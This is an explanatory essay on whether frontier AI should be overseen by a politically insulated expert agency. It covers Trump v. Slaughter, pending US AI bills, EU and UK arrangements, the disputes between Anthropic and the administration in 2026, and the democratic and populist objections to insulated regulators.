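# Insulated expert agencies for frontier AI and the risk of populist backlash

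## What insulated agencies are and who oversees frontier AI today

An insulated agency is a public body whose decisions elected politicians can direct, reverse or punish only under strict conditions. Most rich democracies have several. Central banks set interest rates this way, and many countries have bodies partly independent of ministers that approve medicines or enforce competition law. Lawmakers, company executives and academics have proposed an insulated agency for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of developers build. Creating one would settle who may decide that a model is too dangerous to release and who may overrule that decision. Critics reply that taking these choices away from voters risks provoking a revolt against experts, which could destroy the agency.

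In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals worldwide. In practice, this forced Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone. The law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) recounts in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that the order arrived on a Friday evening, with no published standard behind it and, by Anthropic's account, no details of the security concern. He grants that the government had clear reasons to worry about tools that make cyberattacks easier. An insulated agency might well have made the same decision, but its members would have had to cite a rule, and the President could not have fired them for deciding otherwise.

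Delegation is the transfer of decision-making power from a legislature or government to an unelected body. It does not imply insulation, since a minister can delegate a decision to a civil servant and later overrule her. Technocracy is rule by people who hold power because of their expertise rather than because they won an election. An insulated agency is a limited form of technocracy, because the legislature sets its task and can repeal the law that created it. Populism is politics that sets a virtuous people against a corrupt elite and claims to speak for the people directly, which makes a board of unelected specialists an easy target whatever it decides. Backlash means organised political mobilisation against an institution's right to decide, not only against one of its decisions.

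### The devices of insulation

Legislatures have roughly six ways to put distance between an agency and politicians, and they mix them freely.

A fixed term keeps an official in post past the next election. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve for fourteen years. Removal protection means politicians may dismiss the official only for stated causes such as misconduct; without it, the President could end a fourteen-year term at any time. A multi-member board with staggered terms stops a new government from replacing everyone at once, and the law may cap each party's share of the seats. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, has five seats, and one party may hold no more than three. An agency funded by fees or, like the Federal Reserve, by its own earnings does not depend on politicians for its budget each year. A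 statutory mandate writes the agency's aim into law, so its head can cite the statute in response to unwelcome instructions. If rulings can be appealed only to the courts, ministers cannot reverse them.

Few bodies have the full set, and the written rules are a poor guide to how insulated an agency is. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises US financial markets, has no removal protection in its statute and was protected by convention instead. Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case on the President's power to dismiss officials, observed that the omission had generally not prevented the agency from being independent. Presidents can also increase their control over an agency without firing anyone. In 2025 an executive order extended White House review of draft regulations to many agencies that had previously been exempt.

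The strength of an explicit protection against removal depends on how it is interpreted. The Federal Reserve Act lets the President remove a governor "for cause" but does not define the phrase. When President Donald Trump tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, his lawyers argued that cause covered any concern he might have about a person's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. That reading would have made the protection close to worthless. Cook's lawyers argued that cause covered only inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Supreme Court found the government's definition too lenient and Cook's too stringent. The Court called for a "substantial threshold" but did not specify exactly how high it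 should be.

### Anger, politicisation and de-delegation

Arguments about backlash often conflate anger at a policy, politicisation and de-delegation. A homeowner angry about a rate rise may want the rate cut but still think that the central bank, not the finance minister, should set it. Politicisation starts when elected officials repeatedly challenge the agency's legitimacy in public. De-delegation occurs when someone with the authority to do so formally takes back or narrows the agency's powers, or tightens the controls over it.

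Public anger may sometimes lead to an agency losing power, but either can happen without the other. Tax authorities are unpopular almost everywhere and keep their powers for generations, while an agency can lose its protection even if most voters could not name a single thing it does. The FTC's commissioners, for example, lost their removal protection in 2026 through a lawsuit over a dismissal. The President had justified that dismissal by citing a mismatch with his administration's priorities, not public outrage over an FTC ruling. A poll that finds anger at a regulator is therefore weak evidence that the regulator will lose power. There is also little evidence of voter demand in the mere fact that a law reduces a regulator's powers.

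### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC lawsuit matters for AI because it closed off, in the United States, the most familiar design for an insulated agency.

The legal background is two older Supreme Court cases that conflict on whether Congress can limit the President's power to fire officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court held that Congress could not make the President obtain the Senate's consent before firing a postmaster. *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) arose after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who had described the agency to the press as a "bureaucracy gone insane". Roosevelt gave no cause, although the statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The justices ruled unanimously that Congress could impose that limit, because the FTC's work was mainly "quasi-judicial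 and quasi-legislative" and so did not involve the President's own power. Congress then created a series of commissions whose members the President could not freely dismiss.

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging misconduct. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts ruled for her under *Humphrey's*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed their rulings by six votes to three.

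Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned from the opening of Article II of the Constitution, which vests the executive power in a single President. He argued that officials who carry out the laws exercise that power on the President's behalf, and that the President can answer for what they do only if he can fire them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court, all of which the Court had classed as executive in earlier cases. The majority therefore held the removal protection unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's*.

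Much of the opinion is constitutional history, but Roberts also made an argument about democracy that applies well beyond American law. He wrote that when officials use power badly, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire", and that spreading power among commissions makes this less clear. He added that an agency independent of the President is still subject to politics, because it tends to become more dependent on Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, answered that Congresses and Presidents had long agreed to keep some work at a distance from partisan politics, including work on nuclear energy and the money supply. In her view, the Constitution leaves that choice to them because it does not address removal.

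Gorsuch joined the majority but was uneasy about the result. Congress had given these commissions broad powers to write rules and judge disputes, very possibly because it believed that no President would control them, and now a President does. Congress could take the powers back, but a President who wanted to keep them would veto the bill, so in practice repeal would need a two-thirds majority in each house. Anyone who designs a strong AI regulator has to consider that it could lose its independence later and still keep the wide powers that the legislature granted on the assumption that it would be independent.

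The Federal Reserve is an exception. The majority in *Slaughter* declined to decide its status, and on the same day the Court upheld its governors' removal protection in *Trump v. Cook* by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service summarises the reason as historical: the first Congress set up a national bank whose directors answered to private shareholders and not to the President, a second bank did the same, and the Federal Reserve is their successor. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted with the majority in both, so the exception is not very secure even for central banking.

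That exception would be hard to extend to AI. An agency with the power to stop a release would be giving orders to private companies under an act of Congress, which the majority in *Slaughter* counts as executive power, and no eighteenth-century institution offers a precedent for doing so independently of the President. Before the ruling, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed a licensing regime under an "independent oversight body", and industry leaders endorsed the idea before Congress in 2023. Wilf-Townsend concludes that *Slaughter* rules out this model, and suggests that independent oversight may have to come from auditors outside government, like those an Illinois law of July 2026 requires.

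On removal protection he is almost certainly right. Other devices survive, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several that Congress can still use:

- Senate confirmation of the agency's leaders;
- procedural rules that an agency must follow before it acts;
- a quorum, so that a board with too many empty seats cannot act;
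- a supermajority vote, which on a board with a bare majority for the President's party would require at least one vote from the other side.

These limits can stop a President from pushing a decision through a board, but they cannot make a board decide something that the President opposes. The Congressional Research Service warns that they may also leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all, which would be a serious drawback for a regulator that might have only days to judge a new model. A cap on party seats also does not oblige a President to appoint anyone from the other party, and by the time of the ruling the five-seat FTC had only two members.

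The majority also left a second, narrower opening. It accepted that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work, and contrasted the power to sue with investigative and informative powers. An AI body that only tested models and reported its findings to Congress might therefore keep members protected from removal. It could tell the public that a model was dangerous, but someone who answers to the President would have to decide what to do about it.

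Congress could also write removal protection into an AI statute anyway and hope for a more sympathetic Court, but this would be risky. In earlier cases of this type, the justices struck down the protection but left the rest of the agency in place, so the likely result would be a powerful AI commission under full presidential control.

### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

*Slaughter* binds only the US federal government. American states, the European Union and the United Kingdom can still create insulated AI regulators, but neither the EU nor the UK has set up a separate one for frontier models.

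In the United States, the White House oversees frontier AI. In the days before 4 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. A second order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September. On that occasion, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Appointing the FTC's chairman would have been unusual a year earlier, but since *Slaughter* the chairman serves at the President's pleasure, like any cabinet member.

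The Force adopted its charter in mid-October. It told AI developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. By early December it had set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. *The strongest AI bills yet* also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, a requirement of approval before release. If that is accurate, a voluntary review turned into something close to a licence within six months, without Congress passing a law. This President or the next could undo the arrangement just as fast.

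**European Union.** The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of supervising general-purpose models. It does this through its AI Office, which is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Of the three jurisdictions, only the EU has a statute specifying who may take a frontier model off the market on safety grounds.

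**United Kingdom.** The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It has technical staff and access but no statutory power to block a model. Britain has no dedicated AI act, so its government has never had to specify in law who would decide whether to block one.

### Bills before Congress

The main federal AI bill of 2026 has already changed once since 4 June, when a bipartisan group of House members led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Axios reported at the time, in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), that the White House was sceptical of any approach with strict requirements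 for companies.

The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the same group introduced on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, the bill would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and the assessment of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced and lists no action after that. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September either.

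After the November midterm elections, which handed both houses to the Democrats from January, the proposals became much stricter. Trahan published a revised FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, although she says that the two are still talking. In the first days of December Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. None of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues compare the three, and the differences that bear on who decides are these:

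| Bill | Who tests the models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

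The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities. The Center could also require companies to maintain set levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the Act's provisions would take effect only after eighteen months, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

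All three bills place the new regulator inside the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the President can dismiss at any time, so none would create an insulated agency. Under the SAFE AI Act, the power to block a model would belong to whoever holds the office that issued the order against Anthropic in June. The bills would give that official standards to apply and outside or embedded experts to consult, which is much more than existed in June. Any bill that fails to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

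## The case for a public AI agency shielded from elections

Supporters of an insulated agency object to leaving release decisions with the Commerce Secretary, whoever holds the post. Their arguments concern expertise, commitment, even-handedness and public trust. The first two arguments are much older than AI. The worry about even-handedness was largely hypothetical in AI until 2026, when the US executive twice took drastic action against a single developer.

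### Proposals since 2023

Company executives helped bring the idea to Congress. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke licences. According to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed something similar within days, and two senators introduced a bill for a Digital Platform Commission that would also cover AI. But nine days after the hearing, Altman warned that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI law the EU was then drafting.

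Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework that September. It would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to register with the independent oversight body. To keep their licences, developers would have had to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. The senators also wanted conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to guard against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. They did not specify how long the body's members would serve or who could dismiss them.

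Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants an AI agency stronger than anything the Commerce Department has now. In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, he compared it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress designed the first two to be independent, but the FAA is part of the Transportation Department. Khanna calls himself an "AI democratist" and says that all of us should govern AI, so he may care more about the agency's powers than about its distance from elected officials.

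Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, makes the fullest argument for insulation itself. In *AI has no future without credible regulation*, written a month after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Mukunda (2026) told AI companies that a "strong, expert, insulated regulator" would serve their own interests. He accepts that the decision makes such an agency almost impossible to build, and he offers no legal way around the ruling. He asks the companies to use their money and influence to strengthen the federal government rather than weaken it.

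There are similar proposals in national security. An article in War on the Rocks calls for a statutory agency to review the security of AI models, and the campaign group ControlAI wants an independent AI regulator outside the Commerce Department.

### Expertise

Developers often do not know what a model can do until someone tests it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model in wide use, and that capabilities spread quickly to other developers. A regulator therefore has to test models before release, and again afterwards as users find new uses for them.

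A legislature cannot simply write the tests into a statute, because experts have not agreed on them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed federal framework, noted the lack of agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, an AI's ability to improve itself, and even capabilities relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On this argument, lawmakers should set the aim and let specialists set the thresholds and revise them as the science improves. Congress's slow pace strengthens this argument. The Center Square reported that no federal AI framework had left committee in either chamber months after the White House proposed a legislative blueprint in March 2026.

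These reasons for a legislature to delegate don't explain why the people it delegates to should be hard to dismiss. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models as an ordinary part of a ministry. Mukunda's further argument concerns staff. An evaluator who finds that a favoured company's model is unsafe needs to be able to report it without losing her job. In February 2026 the US government's personnel office completed a policy, now under challenge in court, that lets the administration strip dismissal protection from 50,000 career civil servants. Mukunda argues that a government can draw a researcher from a $1.5 million job to a $150,000 one only by offering a mission and some prestige, and that both disappear when a politician can fire people for their findings. He adds that the Commerce Department's testing body has already lost much of its technical staff.

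But job security may not make up for a tenfold gap in pay. Wilf-Townsend lists civil service salaries and years-long rulemaking among the standard weaknesses of federal agencies, and insulation fixes neither. The lack of agreed tests also weakens the argument, because until they exist, many of the agency's rulings would rest on its members' judgement, which is harder to defend than a measurement when a politician demands the right to overrule it.

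### Commitment

A government that promises to block unsafe models has to keep that promise when a particular model is found unsafe. By then the developer may have spent billions on it, and a foreign rival may be close behind. A politician facing an election gains from the release at once, while the harm may never happen, or may happen under a successor. Developers can foresee this. If they expect ministers to give way, they have less reason to spend time and money on safety, and the public has little reason to believe the promise. Giving the decision to people who gain nothing from the release makes the threat to block it credible.

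The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone generalized this argument in the 1990s, drawing on economists' work on monetary policy. He argued that democratic governments have short time horizons and cannot bind their successors, so even their sincere long-term promises lack credibility. He proposed delegating to what he called non-majoritarian institutions, which by design do not answer directly to voters or elected officials.

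Majone limited the case for insulated agencies to policies meant to make society as a whole better off, such as correcting a market failure. He thought elected politicians should keep decisions that mainly take from one group and give to another. Blocking a model that could help someone make a biological weapon fits the first category fairly well, while deciding how fast AI may replace workers does not. His theory therefore supports an agency with a narrow safety remit, but gives little reason to let specialists manage AI's wider effects on society.

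Investors want a different promise, that the rules will not suddenly become harsher. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (Jamison, 2026) describes what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has sunk money into something it cannot easily sell or move, a government can change the rules at the company's expense. Companies that expect this invest less. Jamison argues that independent regulators reduce the risk because law, procedure and the courts constrain their decisions. On AI, Mukunda similarly argues that companies can plan around a rule they dislike, but not around rules that change every four years or at a President's whim.

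The promise to investors and the promise to the public can conflict. A regulator that discovers a new danger may have to tighten its rules after companies have invested, which is what investors fear. Jamison also concludes that when regulators lose their independence, governments should rely less on regulation wherever markets can do better, a view few supporters of an AI agency would welcome.

So far the American record does not show politicians yielding to developers as the safety argument predicts. The June order against Anthropic was strict, and the problem with it was that nobody outside the government could have predicted it.

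### Even-handedness

An official whom the President can dismiss has good reason to consider which companies the President likes. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and the government is a customer or potential customer of each. The official could use a safety ruling to reward a friend or punish a critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell because the evidence is technical and often secret. Companies would learn to withhold criticism and court people with influence. Supporters of insulation cite two disputes between Anthropic and the administration as evidence that this danger is real.

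**The Pentagon's designation.** In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop these as well. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

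Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Congress created the designation for cases in which an adversary might sabotage a military system, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

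The government gave technical reasons and a democratic one. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of an operation, that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions, and that it was increasingly hostile in the press. Hegseth gave the democratic reason in a public statement, and it was much like the populist objection to expert agencies. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

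Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March (Axios, *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*, 2026) and ruled against the government on most points on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no hearing beforehand. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, thinks she underrated the military's problem. His *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) stresses the uncertainty that arises when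 the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses of it.

Hegseth had made a parallel designation under a second statute, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that one by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and its request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three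 major cases since 2018.

An insulated safety agency would not have prevented this dispute, since it would not choose the military's suppliers. The episode supports the argument indirectly, by showing how officials under presidential control treated a company that had criticised them. But according to Lin's order, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission both stopped using Claude soon after Trump's post, four months before *Slaughter*. These decisions concerned office software, not regulation, but the commissions' formal independence seems to have made little difference.

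The government's reasons for the June export order, which suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had more to do with safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way round the model's safeguards. By his account, reported in Fortune (2026), the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks also said the government had acted reluctantly and the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with its decision, according to the blogger Reece (2026). Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that people could easily achieve the same with other available models. Officials answered that it unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to a later article in Fortune (2026).

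An administration official told Axios that the government acted against Anthropic alone because no other company's model surpassed the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would also have to go through the government (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). That reason is neutral, and Claims Journal (2026) reports that OpenAI also made significant changes at the government's request.

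Other remarks from inside the government are less reassuring. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that personality differences contributed to the hasty use of a "blunt instrument". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might just be an attitude fix, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, eighteen days after the order.

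Any safety regulator will be harder on a company that brushes off its warnings, so the talk about attitude does not prove favouritism. But a company with no published standard to meet has to guess what will please the officials in charge. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not dare to cross the White House. Anthropic itself said, in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". The concern also reached the cabinet, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had by July helped to draft a plan for an independent AI regulator, Claims Journal reported.

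Favouritism could also make oversight too lenient. Wilf-Townsend expects AI to produce a few national champions with large government contracts. He thinks these companies may then use their market power to gain political power, and use that to gain more market power, which the economist Luigi Zingales calls a "Medici vicious circle". An executive that is now hard on Anthropic could later do it unusual favours. People who want stricter rules therefore have as much reason to want insulation as people who resent the June order.

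### Public trust

Few users can judge for themselves whether a model is safe. The developer's assurances are self-interested, and a politician's approval will persuade mainly that politician's supporters. A regulator's clearance will reassure people only if they believe the regulator would have refused a dangerous model. People who believe this will use the product more readily, which is why Mukunda thinks the industry needs a regulator it cannot pressure.

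He cites research from Johns Hopkins University that found even Americans who like AI and use it daily want the government to regulate it. He also cites the Pew Research Center's finding that about 67 per cent of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. His main example of what happens when a regulator is too weak is Boeing, which lobbied for more relaxed oversight by the FAA. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, killing 346 people, and travel sites began to let customers avoid Boeing planes.

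The polling shows that people want a regulator but doubt the one they have. It does not show that insulating an agency from elections would remove that doubt. Some of the 67 per cent may distrust any federal body, and a board that voters cannot remove might make them more suspicious. Boeing is also an imperfect example. Mukunda presents the FAA as a regulator that the industry had weakened and captured, and long terms of office do little to prevent that. Preventing it takes other rules, such as the limits on conflicts of interest that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed.

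### The nuclear objection

Critics of a licensing agency often point to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress established in 1974, as proof that such bodies stifle the industries they oversee. According to Trump's executive order of May 2025, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. Critics argue, plausibly, that delay is the safest choice for a regulator's members because the public blames them for accidents but rarely thanks them for approvals, and that insulation removes the politicians who might hurry them along.

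The decline had other causes besides the commission. Utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and construction and borrowing costs rose. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought stricter rules. Licensing added to the cost of the remaining reactors, but it is hard to say how much of the decline it explains.

Much of the commission's caution also came from its mandate, which a legislature can change without reducing an agency's independence. Congress had told the commission to protect public health and safety, and had given it little reason to consider the benefits of nuclear power. In 2024 the ADVANCE Act required it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit those benefits. In 2025 the White House also reduced the commission's independence. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory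 Commission’s Independence* lists executive orders that put the commission's rulemaking under White House oversight, shortened its licensing timelines and told it to consult the Defense and Energy Departments about radiation limits.

Delay would still hurt AI developers more than it hurts reactor owners, because a reactor runs for decades while a competitor may overtake a new model within months. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour government enforcement, acknowledge the risk of overregulation. A statute could give the agency a few weeks to decide and allow the release if the agency missed the deadline, though the hardest cases would then be the most likely to go ahead without a decision. Licensing can also protect the companies that already dominate. Brookings compares a licence to a moat, because a newcomer needs the regulator's approval before it can compete for customers. This is a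 good reason to limit licensing to the few most capable models.

Even some opponents of a fixed safety regulator want some insulation from politics. In an opinion article on his office's website, Rep. Liccardo of California proposes that the Commerce Department's testing body identify the industry's best safety practices, and that companies that meet them be shielded from liability under state law. He also wants firewalls to keep political influence out of the testing body's work, "particularly under this administration".

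## The case for keeping AI rules under elected control

People who want AI rules to stay under democratic control disagree about which elected politicians should have that control, and some would rather let citizens decide directly. But they all object that the members of an insulated agency would impose costs and risks on people who cannot vote them out.

### Who wants elected control

Presidentialists, like the majority in *Trump v. Slaughter*, hold that anyone who exercises executive power must answer to the elected president. Trump went much further on 14 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development. He posted that the only control required was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and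 REGULATORY power" over the companies (The New Daily, 2026, *Trump*). *Slaughter* doesn't support a claim this broad, since Congress can still write binding safety standards for the President's officials to enforce.

Defenders of legislatures think decisions about acceptable risk, jobs and the power of companies belong in Congress, where opponents have to argue in public. John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, told reporters on the day of Trump's post that "Congress has a job to do" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*). The obvious objection is that legislators don't know enough about AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, has said that he has never used an AI chatbot, and he told the same reporters that Congress "is not the expert on this subject". But legislators set speed limits without being engineers. They need advice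 on what a model can do, and can then decide how much danger their constituents should accept.

Participatory democrats want citizens to take part in the reasoning, not just choose who does it. In the introduction to the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) ask how to engage with AI "and on whose terms". The handbook's contributors are mostly interested in using AI to improve public deliberation, so it is more useful on methods than on who should license a model.

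Populists distrust both experts and companies, to varying degrees. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, directs his anger at the companies. He has said that the American people and people throughout the world must determine the future of humanity, not "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". He spoke of an elite and a people, as populists do, but he is happy to take advice from scientists. That month he also attended an AI conference alongside Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, the Associated Press reported.

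Distrust of AI companies produces some broad coalitions. On 16 September, a group that included the consumer advocates Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders, asking Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. The letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), did not specify which part of the government should set them, and the signatories might well have disagreed if it had.

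### Why the people who weigh risks should be removable

The democratic argument starts from how AI safety rules distribute harm and risk among the public. A regulator that delays a model that could help design both medicines and pathogens harms patients who needed the medicines, while allowing its release exposes everyone to some risk of an attack, including people who will never use the model.

Expertise cannot settle how to weigh a model's risks against its benefits. Suppose evaluators agree that releasing a certain model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people, and that the model would speed up medical research enough to save 300 lives. The expected number of deaths from release is 100, so comparing deaths with lives saved favours release. Someone who gives extra weight to catastrophes, or who thinks causing deaths is worse than failing to prevent them, would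 block the model. Better tests would not resolve this disagreement, because both sides already accept the same estimates.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that many, if not most, of the choices in regulating AI are "deeply value-laden". They say modern societies make such trade-offs through law and politics that ultimately answer to citizens, and they call it a democratic deficit when industry bodies make these choices instead.

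The conclusion that the people affected should be able to remove whoever does the weighing is the step most open to challenge. Democracies let judges and central bankers make decisions that bring large gains to some people and large losses to others, and a legislature can still change the law they work under. Hadfield and Clark themselves would have governments set the required outcomes and let licensed private regulators find ways to achieve them. That arrangement satisfies the democratic argument only if the outcomes are specific. If a statute requires an agency to prevent "unreasonable risk", the agency decides what is reasonable, which is the value judgement the legislature was supposed to make. The legislature can repeal the statute, but that is a poor remedy for a single bad decision.

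Elections are also an imperfect way to remove someone over AI. A voter has one vote to cover AI, taxes, immigration and every other issue. The Constitution prevents Trump from winning a third term, so Americans who dislike his AI decisions can vote against his party but not against him. Many of the people affected have no vote at all. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's models in June, none of the foreigners outside the United States could vote against the President responsible. Elected control therefore gives a say to only some of the people the argument is meant to protect, although an insulated agency would be no more democratic in this respect, because foreigners could not remove its members either.

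### Why insulation might lead to revolt

Besides the argument of principle, critics make a prediction: taking decisions away from voters will eventually turn voters against the people who make them.

Peter Mair, an Irish political scientist, supplied much of the reasoning. In *Ruling the Void* (2013), he described how citizens in Western Europe were withdrawing from party politics, as falling turnout and party membership showed, while party leaders were retreating into the institutions of the state. Politicians who no longer had a strong base of loyal supporters found it convenient to pass decisions to courts, central banks and the European Union, where party competition had little influence. His *Political Opposition and the European Union* (2007) explains how this could produce a revolt. Voters who dislike a government's policy can support another party, but there is often no party they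 can elect to change an EU policy. Mair argued that people who cannot organise opposition within the EU are almost forced to organise opposition to it.

Suppose an AI agency blocks a model that small businesses badly want. If a minister had made the decision, the opposition could promise to reverse it. But if the minister cannot overrule the agency, the opposition has to promise to abolish the agency, or at least end its independence. A dispute about one model could then become a backlash against the agency's right to decide.

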